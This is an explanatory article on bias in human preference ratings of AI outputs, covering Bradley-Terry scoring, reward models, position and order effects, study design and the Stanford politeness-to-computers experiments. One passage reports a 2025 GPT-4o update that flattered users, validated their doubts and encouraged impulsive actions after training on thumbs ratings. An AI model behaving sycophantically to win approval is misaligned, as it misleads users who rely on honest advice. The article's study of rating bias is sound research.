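# Bias in human preference ratings of AI outputs, including effects of the rater's session

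## What is a preference rating, and when is it biased?

A preference rating is a person's judgement of something an AI system has produced, usually a written answer. The rater picks the better of two answers, scores one on a scale, or presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers need these judgements because most of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. For example, somebody has to read a letter of condolence to know whether it is good. Ratings are mainly used to rank AI systems and to train them to produce more of what raters like.

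A rating can depend on more than the answer being rated. A person might score the same text differently after reading ten bad answers, or when the system itself asks for the score. A rating bias is a systematic shift in ratings caused by something other than the property they are meant to measure. Because AI systems are trained on ratings, a bias in them can carry over into a system's behaviour.

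### How people give ratings

The best-known collection of pairwise choices comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models for free. A visitor types a question and sees two answers side by side, from models whose names stay hidden until the vote. The visitor can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's own paper, describes how the platform chooses which models to pair and turns votes into a ranking.

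Some raters score each answer on a scale instead of choosing between answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Other datasets use a hundred-point scale. Scores are harder to compare across time than choices, because raters have to keep a standard in mind and that standard changes. Arena voters compare two answers, but they can also make an absolute judgment by pressing "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked the use of this button across 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the "both are bad" share of votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Yet in 2024 the stronger model of a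 pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner. The log contains no question text, so harder questions may explain part of the rise, but the rise remained after controlling for language and difficulty and also appeared when the same voters were tracked over time.

Thumbs are the usual format in commercial products. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, most commonly with thumbs. The 13 eBay users who tested their prototype disagreed about whether a thumb referred to the text just generated or to the whole feature. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted about 200 thumbs in some 36,000 turns of conversation with a chat assistant for software developers, or 0.6%, so thumbs data comes from a small, self-selected minority.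 Some products collect other reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a heart emoji, which is also rare but correlates with longer-term satisfaction.

### Who gives them

Developers have traditionally paid annotators to do this work. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's social chatbot team gives trained annotators a character description and asks them to rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. Users are a cheaper source of ratings. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) notes that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but they have no incentive to choose carefully and nobody checks whether they do.

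Experts are a much smaller group. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes experienced staff who spend time with each new model before launch, partly to catch what automated tests and user ratings miss. Experts can also check other raters' work. Hosking and his co-authors reviewed 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that the crowdworkers had missed factual errors, particularly in answers with an assertive tone.

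### From votes to scores

Both uses of ratings commonly start from the same piece of statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each competitor a hidden score and converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. Here a and b are the scores of A and B, and exp, the exponential function, raises 2.718… to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that votes between pairs can determine only the differences between scores, because adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions. A high score therefore means that an answer beats its rivals, which may all be poor.

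An analyst ranks systems by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena's published score is a rescaled Bradley-Terry score, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists conditions it depends on, including unbiased sampling of the contests and a chain of contests linking every model to every other. The Bradley-Terry formula is also an approximation. In 1.8 million Arena votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that contests between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the error matters more to a laboratory comparing its new version with the old one than to a reader of the ranking.

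To train a chatbot on preference ratings, developers build a second model, called a reward model, that learns from the ratings to predict which output people will prefer. They often take an existing language model and replace its last layer with a part that produces a single number for each question and answer. They then adjust the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's starting point. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

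Suppose two answers are equally good and each would score 2 on quality alone. Answer A is longer, and raters like length (one of several features besides quality that win votes) enough to add 0.4 to its score. So a is 2.4 and b is 2, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), which is 1 / 1.67, or about 0.60. A wins roughly 60 votes in every 100. The votes would be the same if A were really better by 0.4 and length had no effect. Nobody can distinguish the two cases using only the votes, and a reward model trained on many such pairs will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

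Training can enlarge the effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates that, at the ideal end point of training, an unearned reward of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over its rival by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With a Δr of 0.4 and an illustrative λ of 0.2, the odds are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. Real training runs do not reach that ideal point, and developers have to measure how close they get.

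### Bias, noise and taste

Raters also misread sentences, lose patience and click at random, which adds noise to their ratings. In Cai and Li's model, a rater picks A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of careful raters who would pick A, and η runs from 0 for someone choosing at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If 70% of careful raters prefer A and η is 1/2, A gets 60% of the ratings, so the noise shrinks A's lead but doesn't reverse it.

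Adding more raters reduces noise but doesn't reduce a bias they share. Without the bonus for length, 100 raters would split their votes about evenly between the two equally good answers, with a typical chance error of 5 percentage points. With 10,000 raters, the typical error falls to half a point. With the bonus, the longer answer gets about 60% of the votes in both cases, with about the same chance errors as before, so the larger sample makes the mistaken conclusion that the longer answer is better look more certain.

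A bias can shift the average rating even if it affects only some raters. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from people whose judgement has shifted by δ, the average shifts by f times δ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a hypothetical example in which a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 points, which moves an even contest from 50% to 53%. That change would be hard to distinguish from noise in a sample of 100 votes, but in a sample of 10,000 it is six times the typical error, and an analyst would report it as a solid finding. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain from distressing annotation work makes raters favour comforting answers, but this is so far a hypothesis.

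Raters can disagree because their tastes differ. If one reader wants a full explanation and another wants two lines, neither has made an error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. For example, "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. A developer might offer different answers to users who value different things, but should rewrite the question if raters have read the word differently.

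Some ratings may express no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored the same answer to the same question more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of 44 such inconsistencies to raters having no real opinion, and 14 to preferences that raters had made up on the spot. They had selected this small set of cases for large gaps between scores, so the shares do not describe ratings in general.

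Unreliable raters can also lean in one direction. In a second dataset, where people judged how harmful requests were, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a hundred-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale itself, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, the link is a reason not to assume that erratic ratings cancel out.

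### Four kinds of session context

A session is one continuous sitting, either a conversation with an AI system or a series of rating tasks. A session's influence on a score can mean four things, and a study of one is not enough to draw conclusions about the others.

A participant rating comes from the person who held the conversation, and an outside rating comes from someone who only read the transcript. Meta collects both kinds. Its annotators either judge the last reply in a finished chat or talk to an AI character themselves and judge each turn. Nie and colleagues report that their latest reward model predicted about 75% of the choices made by readers and 65% of those made by participants. They attribute the difference to how changeable live conversation is, but these figures don't measure which group judged better.

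A chatbot may itself ask the user for a score at the end of a conversation. The worry is that users will then score it higher out of politeness, as restaurant guests might when their waiter asks about the meal. The score can instead be collected on a separate form, so that the chatbot isn't the one asking.

Raters may also score a response before they know its consequences. Advice about a job or a medicine can read well but turn out badly, and only a hindsight rating, which the user gives after seeing the outcome, can reflect that.

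Finally, the rater may have seen or scored other items just before. An order effect is a change in a score caused by those earlier items, as when a middling answer looks poor after an excellent one. These effects don't always occur. On Arena, for example, Chen and colleagues found that voters were no harsher in their next verdict after a contest between strong models.

A single rating can combine several of these. A user who gives a thumbs-up at the end of a chat has taken part in it, is rating it inside the product, and usually does not know yet whether the advice works. Nie and colleagues observed that users often left an early clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thanks or good night. Models trained to predict these ratings therefore favoured long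 answers over clarifying questions, and the team decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a direct training target.

### Biased relative to what?

An effect of context on a rating is a bias only relative to a target, which is what the rating is supposed to measure. Suppose a user enjoys a long conversation and rates it 9 out of 10, while a stranger who reads the transcript rates it 6. If the target is the user's experience, the user's rating is more accurate and the stranger has missed something. If the target is factual quality, the user's enjoyment should not count, and the 9 may well be too high. If the target is long-term benefit, both ratings are guesses until somebody finds out what the user did next and how it went.

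A single overall score tends to combine these targets. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with a separate check for ten kinds of error and found that refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Those scores may have been a sound record of what readers liked, but they would have misled anyone who used them to measure accuracy.

OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In trials, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later, because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive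 actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI later said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The ratings were about right as a measure of whether users liked the answers that day, but OpenAI had wanted them to measure more than that. It has since committed to blocking a launch based on expert judgement even when user trials look good.

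## How can a study separate rating bias from a real difference in quality?

In the last section's example, the longer of two equally good answers won 60% of the votes, but a real difference in quality could have produced the same result. Researchers call two causes confounded when the data fit both equally well. To separate bias from quality, a study can keep the output the same and change something about the rating, such as who gives it, when, or in what setting.

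### Assigning the rating condition at random

The most direct design is to assign raters at random to different rating conditions and have every group score the same material. Each group then has a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. If the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would produce, the condition caused the difference.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, used this design on tweets rather than AI outputs. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task that asked whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. The share was 33.5% among those who answered the hate speech question for their whole batch of up to 50 tweets before starting on offensive language.

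Kern and colleagues' experiment shows that the task's layout changed the labels, but not why. Annotators found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when that question came in the first batch and in 54.4% when it came in the second. By the second batch they were more tired, but they had also already read and labelled every tweet once. The paper mentions fatigue only as a possible explanation. A gap between conditions also doesn't show which group was right, and if more people quit in one condition than in another, the groups that finish are no longer comparable.

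Researchers can also put every rater through every condition, so that a strict rater is strict in all of them. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people each talked to four chatbots with neutral names such as "Model A", with the screen positions and the order of topics randomised. Each participant typed one opening prompt and picked a favourite among the four replies before the conversations diverged. That first choice compares answers to the same prompt, whereas the ratings at the end also depend on what the participant went on to say to each chatbot, and for how long.

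### Participants and outsiders on the same transcript

A study can also have the person who held a conversation and an outsider score the same transcript. The content is then identical, so any systematic gap comes from the raters. But participants and outsiders differ in several ways at once:

- Information: the participant knows what he meant to ask and may know whether the answer solved his problem, while the outsider has only the words.
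- Personal stake: the participant may have enjoyed the conversation, or may be reluctant to admit that he wasted an hour on it.
- Effort: the participant had to read each reply in order to respond to it, while an outsider working through a pile of transcripts may skim.
- Self-selection: people who choose to rate are rarely typical of all users. The 530 people in the *PRISM-X* experiment were those who came back from an earlier group of 1,500, and people who dislike chatbots may have been less willing to return.

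New information can change a rater's scores even when the output stays the same. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) had English speakers who did not speak Portuguese record a request, which a system then translated into Portuguese. The speakers rated how usable the translation was on a five-point scale, then rated it again after learning how well a Portuguese reader had understood it. Average scores fell by 0.19 to 0.40 points, depending on the group of speakers.

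The same study compared participants with outsiders. About a fifth of the speakers dropped out before the survey, and replacements who had not taken part rated their exchanges. After adjustment for translation quality and other factors, the two groups' scores differed by 0.009 points (p = 0.873). By the usual approximation, those figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to +0.1, so a large gap is unlikely in this setting. However, the replacements rated only the dropouts' exchanges, which are not a random sample. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hold a conversation or read one. They can also tell outsiders what the participant wanted. Personal stake is harder to remove because it comes with taking part.

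### Swapping positions

If raters always see answer A first, a study can't separate A's quality from the advantage of being shown first. It can fix this by showing half the raters A first and the other half B first.

Take a hypothetical study with 1,000 votes in each order, in which A wins 56% when shown first and 46% when shown second. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the scale on which Bradley-Terry scores lie. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm, and an even chance has log-odds of zero. Let q be A's lead in quality and s the bonus for being shown first:

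A first: q + s = ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.241

A second: q − s = ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.160

Half the sum of the two lines gives q = 0.040, and half the difference gives s = 0.201. In terms of probabilities, A would win about 51% of votes if position had no effect, and an answer exactly as good as its rival would win about 55% when shown first. With 1,000 votes in each order, the 95% interval for A's true share runs from about 49% to 53%. The study has therefore found a position effect but has not established that A is better, although A would have appeared to win clearly if it had always been shown first.

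Real datasets often don't include the same answers in swapped order. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether this was a position effect or whether stronger models had written more of the second answers. The human results in *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models and people understand persuasion, are similarly hard to interpret because the correct option came second in most of the items annotators saw.

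When researchers randomised the order of the answers, people sometimes showed no overall preference for either position. In the data used by *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), humans chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read the two answers, also found no significant preference for either position (p = 0.593). An even split overall could still hide some raters who favour the first answer and others who favour the second.

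Averaging over the two orders removes the tilt towards one side, but it can also make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. In *OSCAR*, a study of AI judges, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect when the analyst ignores position. For answers of nearly equal quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the share of equal pairs in which it picks the first answer minus the share in which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first answer in 90% of equal pairs has a D of 0.8, so it appears only 36% as sensitive as it is. In the hypothetical study above, D is 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1, and the loss is 1%. Correcting for this loss therefore matters for strongly biased judges and hardly at all for people with a slight lean.

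### Random item order and hidden repeats

Raters usually work through a list of answers. If they all see it in the same order, a study can't separate the quality of the fortieth answer from the effect of coming fortieth. Shuffling the list separately for each rater gives every answer a mix of early and late positions, which makes comparisons between answers fair on average. If the analyst also records the positions, they can estimate how scores drift over the session, because some raters saw a given answer early and others saw it late. This doesn't show what causes the drift, since tiredness and practice both increase with the number of items rated. To test whether the previous answer affects a score, the analyst can compare scores given after a good answer with scores given after a bad one.

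Some studies shuffle but don't take this second step. *DARC* (2026), which tests a method for choosing answers that people are less likely to disagree about, acknowledges that ratings may depend on the annotator or the session. It uses randomisation, blinding and five raters per item to limit these effects. These precautions protect the comparison between methods but don't measure the size of the session effect.

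A hidden repeat is an item that raters score again later without warning. The average change between the first and second scores shows whether a rater has drifted, and the spread of the changes shows how inconsistent the rater is. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to judge on a five-point scale how similar two answers were, and showed some pairs again after a long delay. The raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The second showing also reversed the order of the two answers, so the changed scores could come from order, time or noise. With only 24 cases, the true rate of exact agreement for overall similarity could be between about 47% and 82%.

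Having raters score the same answers twice can make them seem more reliable than they are. A rater who remembers his earlier score will look more consistent than he is. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who steadily misreads the question will also look consistent. For example, someone who takes "helpful" to mean "long" can give every answer the same score both times.

The study of similarity also included pairs of identical answers to check that raters were paying attention. Such pairs can also reveal position bias when raters are asked to choose the better answer. The two answers don't differ in quality, so if raters pick one side more often than chance would explain, the cause has to be its position.

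### Altering one feature

Researchers can also show the same answer in two versions that differ in one respect. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studied advertisements inside chatbot answers by having people compare the same pairs with and without an advertising label. If preferences change, the label is responsible. Such a change may not be a bias, however, because a reader who marks an answer down on learning that it contains an advertisement may be using relevant information. Whether it counts as bias depends on what the rating is meant to measure.

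Another version of this design compares ratings of two texts that have the same meaning but different wording. In the harm ratings mentioned in the last section, Ghafouri and colleagues found three such pairs of requests. In 16.7% of 281 cases, one person's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it. Some of these gaps may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be measured here because no rater scored the same wording twice.

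Length is harder to change on its own because cutting an answer usually removes content, so analysts often adjust for it statistically instead. *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimates that about 66% of the advantage its excellent outputs had in human choices was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps an excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of that 66% may reflect real quality, since a better answer is often longer because it covers more.

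### A model that combines the causes

Several of these influences are usually present at once. A mixed-effects model estimates them together by treating each score as a sum:

score = output quality + rater severity + session condition + place in the sequence + error

Suppose an average rater would give an answer 3.5 out of 5 under standard conditions. This rater is strict, which takes off 0.5. The chatbot itself asked for the score, which adds 0.2. The answer was the twentieth one rated, and scores fall by 0.01 with each item, which takes off another 0.2. The model predicts 3.0. If the rater gives a 4, the remaining 1.0 is error, which covers everything the model leaves out.

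The model is called "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a quantity of direct interest, such as the 0.2 for being asked by the chatbot, and the model estimates it as a single number. A random effect covers a group of which the study has only a sample, such as raters. The conclusions should hold for raters who were not in the study, so the model assumes that severity follows a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. Analysts often treat questions or documents as random effects too, and the systems under comparison as fixed effects. A later section describes fuller models of severity.

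*ScholarEval* (2025), which had experts rate feedback on research ideas, notes that several ratings from one person are not independent, although an ordinary t-test (the standard check on a difference between two averages) assumes that they are. Ignoring this problem produces false discoveries. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated ratings of equally good systems, with realistic differences between annotators and between documents, and traditional tests showed a difference between the systems far too often. For its own data, the study used an ordered model, which does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

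Raters can also differ in how strongly a condition affects them. Politeness might raise one person's ratings by half a point and have no effect on another's. Analysts allow for this by giving each rater a separate condition effect, called a random slope. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) does this for both workers and items. Leaving the slopes out tends to make the average effect look more certain than it is.

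A statistical model cannot separate rating bias from quality if the study design confounds them. If one group of raters scored only system A and another scored only system B, a lenient first group and a better system A would produce the same data. Systems therefore need to have raters in common, and items need to appear at different places in the list. Adding terms to the model to adjust for bias can also remove real differences in quality. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) included word count in its model when comparing chatbot and clinician advice on diabetes. This adjustment can remove the benefit of a fuller explanation along with any preference for length.

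### How many ratings a study needs

A well-designed study can still be too small. Statisticians plan a study's size around its significance level and power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose each output gets one score under each of two conditions, the true shift is 0.2 points, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5. The number of pairs needed is approximately

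n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.2)² = 7.84 × 56.25 = 441

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 100 pairs, the study would detect the shift only about 27% of the time. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take 1,764 pairs, four times the 441 needed for a shift of 0.2.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If each rater supplies ten pairs and the differences from one rater have a correlation of 0.1, the number of pairs required rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 838. Human evaluations are often much smaller. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reported that recent studies of text summaries typically used 50 to 100 examples. For systems that differed only slightly on an automatic measure, it estimated a power of about 20% with 100 examples and 50% with 500. If a study of that size finds no bias, this is weak evidence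 that the bias is absent.

### When a bias changes the ranking

A bias that adds the same amount b to every system's score does not affect comparisons between systems, because (A + b) − (B + b) = A − B. If the bias adds different amounts to two systems' scores, the gap between them changes by the difference between those amounts. The order reverses when that difference favours the weaker system and is larger than the true gap. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) derives a condition of this kind for averaged ratings.

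The top of the rating scale can also reverse a ranking, even when every rater adds the same bonus. Suppose all of system A's answers deserve a 4, while 60% of system B's deserve a 5 and the rest deserve a 3. B's average is 4.2, so B is better. Now suppose every rater adds a point out of politeness, but the scale stops at 5. All of A's answers rise to 5. B's best answers stay at 5 and its weaker ones rise from 3 to 4, so B averages 4.6 and A appears better.

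| Bonus | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.2 | B |
| 0.5 for both, no ceiling | 4.5 | 4.7 | B |
| 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B, no ceiling | 4.5 | 4.3 | A |
| 1 for both, ceiling at 5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | A |

A constant bonus still matters when someone uses the score itself. A company that releases any system with an average of at least 4.5 would release both systems in the second row, although neither deserves it. The bonus also matters when only some systems received it, such as when one chatbot asked its users for a score and the other's users filled in a separate form.

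Position effects can also be the same for every system or differ between systems. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a 1977 version of the model that multiplies the odds of whichever competitor comes first by a constant, like a home advantage in sport. In the worked example above, that constant is exp(0.201), or about 1.22. A more flexible version gives each team one strength at home and another away. Applied to answers, it would allow for some systems gaining more than others when their answers are read first.

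More data will not always separate a bonus that judges give a particular system from that system's quality. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues describe a case with two families of AI models where a change in the systems' scores can exactly offset a change in the judges' favouritism towards their own family. Both explanations then predict the same votes.

### Why agreement between raters is not enough

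Studies often report how well their raters agreed, and readers may take high agreement as a sign that the ratings are sound. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed part compares scores that different raters gave to the same item, while the expected part compares scores drawn at random from the whole dataset. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

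If all raters add one point to every score, the differences between scores don't change, so neither does agreement as measured by alpha. A shared preference for long answers can raise alpha. Suppose the true quality of the answers has a variance of 0.5 and the raters' noise adds another 0.5. The version of alpha based on squared differences is then 1 − 0.5/1.0, or 0.50. Now suppose half the answers are long, length is unrelated to quality, and every rater gives the long answers an extra point. Raters disagree about each answer as much as before, but the scores of different answers are further apart, which raises the total variance to 1.25. Alpha rises to 1 − 0.5/1.25, or 0.60, even though the ratings are now less accurate.

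Averaging a panel's ratings, like adding raters, reduces noise but not a bias that all the raters share. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, below the usual standard for reliable data, while the reliability of the panel averages was 0.802. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its data in half and found that the halves matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. This check can't detect a shared bias either, because the bias would appear in both halves.

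Agreement also rises when researchers discard the judgments that differ most. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each task and dropped the tasks where even those were far apart. Their agreement score, a weighted kappa with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.489 to 0.843. The cleaning may well have removed careless work, but it would have kept any bias the remaining annotators shared. To find a shared bias, researchers have to compare the ratings with something outside the group, such as an independent fact-check or a second group's ratings of the same answers under a different condition.

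## Do people score a system more kindly when it asks them itself?

People tend to give the answers that the person asking would like to hear, which survey researchers call interviewer bias. Users may do the same when a chatbot asks them to rate it. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested this idea with desktop computers in the 1990s.

### The Stanford experiment

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, recruited 30 Stanford undergraduates who were experienced users of e-mail and word processors. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, later repeated the experiment and describes its steps:

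1. Tutoring: the computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, and the student marked how much he already knew about each. The students believed that the program was choosing facts to suit them, but they all saw the same 20 in the same order.
2. Testing: the student answered 12 multiple-choice questions.
3. Scoring: the computer told every student that he had got 8 of the 12 right. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, so that the student would know which opinion was the polite one.
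4. Evaluation: the student rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "fair" and "friendly".

Only the last step differed between groups. Ten students gave their ratings on the computer they had just worked with, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. To keep human touches to a minimum, the researchers gave the program no face or voice and had it call itself "this computer", never "I".

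Heyselaar dates the original experiment to 1994 and reports average scores of 5.6 out of 10 from students who answered on the same computer and 4.5 from those who answered on a different one. Students who answered on paper also gave significantly lower scores than the same-computer group, according to *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), a dissertation that reviews this research. Nass and his colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a computer that spoke.

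The 1.1-point gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The estimate is also imprecise, since the published test statistic implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.8 points. With ten people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. It would usually miss a smaller effect, and when a smaller effect did reach significance, chance would have made it look bigger than it was.

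The researchers also compared how much the students in each group disagreed. They reasoned that honest answers vary more than polite ones, because politeness pushes everybody towards the same reply. On a typical adjective, the standard deviation was 2.0 among students who answered on the same computer and 2.5 among those who answered on the other. The difference was significant in a test that treats the 21 adjectives as independent. But each group's 21 figures all came from the same ten students, so the test overstates the certainty. The narrower spread could also arise if the ten students in that group happened to be alike.

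Afterwards the researchers asked the students about their answers. Schneider reports that all of them said their condition had made no difference. Those who had rated the tutor on its own machine said they would have answered the same way on another, and all of them thought it unnecessary to be courteous to a computer. Each student had experienced only one condition, so he was guessing about the others. (A later section discusses what such denials are worth as evidence.)

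### Politeness without reflection, and other explanations

In a review of their group's experiments, Nass and Moon describe politeness as an overlearned behaviour, one practised so often that it no longer takes thought. On this account, a machine that uses words, responds to what the user does and fills a teacher's role gives enough social cues to trigger the habit, even if the user doesn't believe it has feelings. Nass and Moon therefore reject the explanations that people consciously think of the computer as human or choose to treat it socially. The students' denials fit this account, since people may not notice a habit at work, but they would fit just as well if politeness had played no part.

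The broader theory is known as Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, and have not had time to adapt to machines. They concluded that everyone responds to computers socially, whatever their age or experience. The theory therefore predicts that the effect should not have faded as computers became ordinary.

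Other experiments suggest that people behave differently depending on whether they believe their partner is a human or a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) gave participants the same interviewer, labelled either human or computer, and people tried harder to impress the "human". Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, likewise found that people behaved differently in a text conversation if they thought they were talking to a person. Both results suggest that people are less polite to computers than to other people, but neither rules out some politeness towards computers.

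The Stanford result has at least three rival explanations. One is a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and go along with it. That is easy to guess when a program praises itself and then asks for an opinion. But every group saw the praise, so the praise can't explain the gap unless it had more influence on the screen where it had just appeared.

Students may also have been polite to people rather than to the machine. They could easily have assumed that whatever they typed into the tutoring program would go to the person who wrote it, and that a different computer was more neutral. The encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors* summarises a study by Hong and Sundar (2011), which found that people using cloud services judged the company behind the service rather than the machine in front of them.

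Finally, the same screen and keyboard may remind students of the session, while walking to another room interrupts their recall. Better recall should make ratings reflect the experience more accurately, but not always more kindly. If recall explains the effect, a bad tutor should therefore score lower when students rate it on its own machine. If politeness explains it, the tutor should score higher there. The Stanford students all had the same tutor, so the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

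### Replications and failures

Heyselaar ran the closest replication in 2022, with 132 participants from a Dutch university's volunteer pool. She followed the original scripts, used the same 21 adjectives and left out the paper condition. The average rating was 5.7 both for the 74 people who answered on the same computer and for the 58 who answered on an identical computer next door. The spread of answers did not differ significantly either (2.2 and 2.1). Her figures imply a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.4 to +0.3 standard deviations, which rules out anything close to the original effect but does not rule out a small one.

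Heyselaar's explanation is that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new, and a computer that taught and commented was still strange in the early 1990s. But the replication also differed from the original in country and equipment, and the true effect may be much smaller than it appeared in the original study, which had ten people per group. Heyselaar also suggests that participants today may assume that all computers are connected, and so have been polite on both. The Dutch participants' scores in both conditions were close to the 5.6 that the Stanford students gave on the same computer. Politeness in both conditions would produce such scores, but they could also mean that the Dutch participants liked the tutor more.

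Age differences offer some support for the novelty explanation. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. The older group may have kept a habit from when computers were new to them. However, results for such narrow subgroups often fail to replicate, and an older experiment suggests the opposite. According to Schneider, Johnson and colleagues (2004) found that flattery from a computer improved the ratings of experienced users but not of inexperienced ones.

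In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) tested personal digital assistants (handheld computers) and did not find the politeness that the Stanford group had reported.

Researchers in Germany later adapted the Stanford procedure for smartphones. A phone taught 108 volunteers facts about Canada, tested them and praised its own help. The volunteers then rated its teaching on that phone, on another phone of the same model or on their own phone. Scores on the tutoring phone and the other phone, the comparison that matches the Stanford one, did not differ significantly (p = 0.82). People who answered on their own phones gave significantly lower scores, about 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.9 on the tutoring phone. Most of that drop came from the 17 people who felt closest to their phones, who gave an average of 5.6. The researchers suggested that people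 might side with their own phone against a stranger's. People may also feel freer to criticise on their own device.

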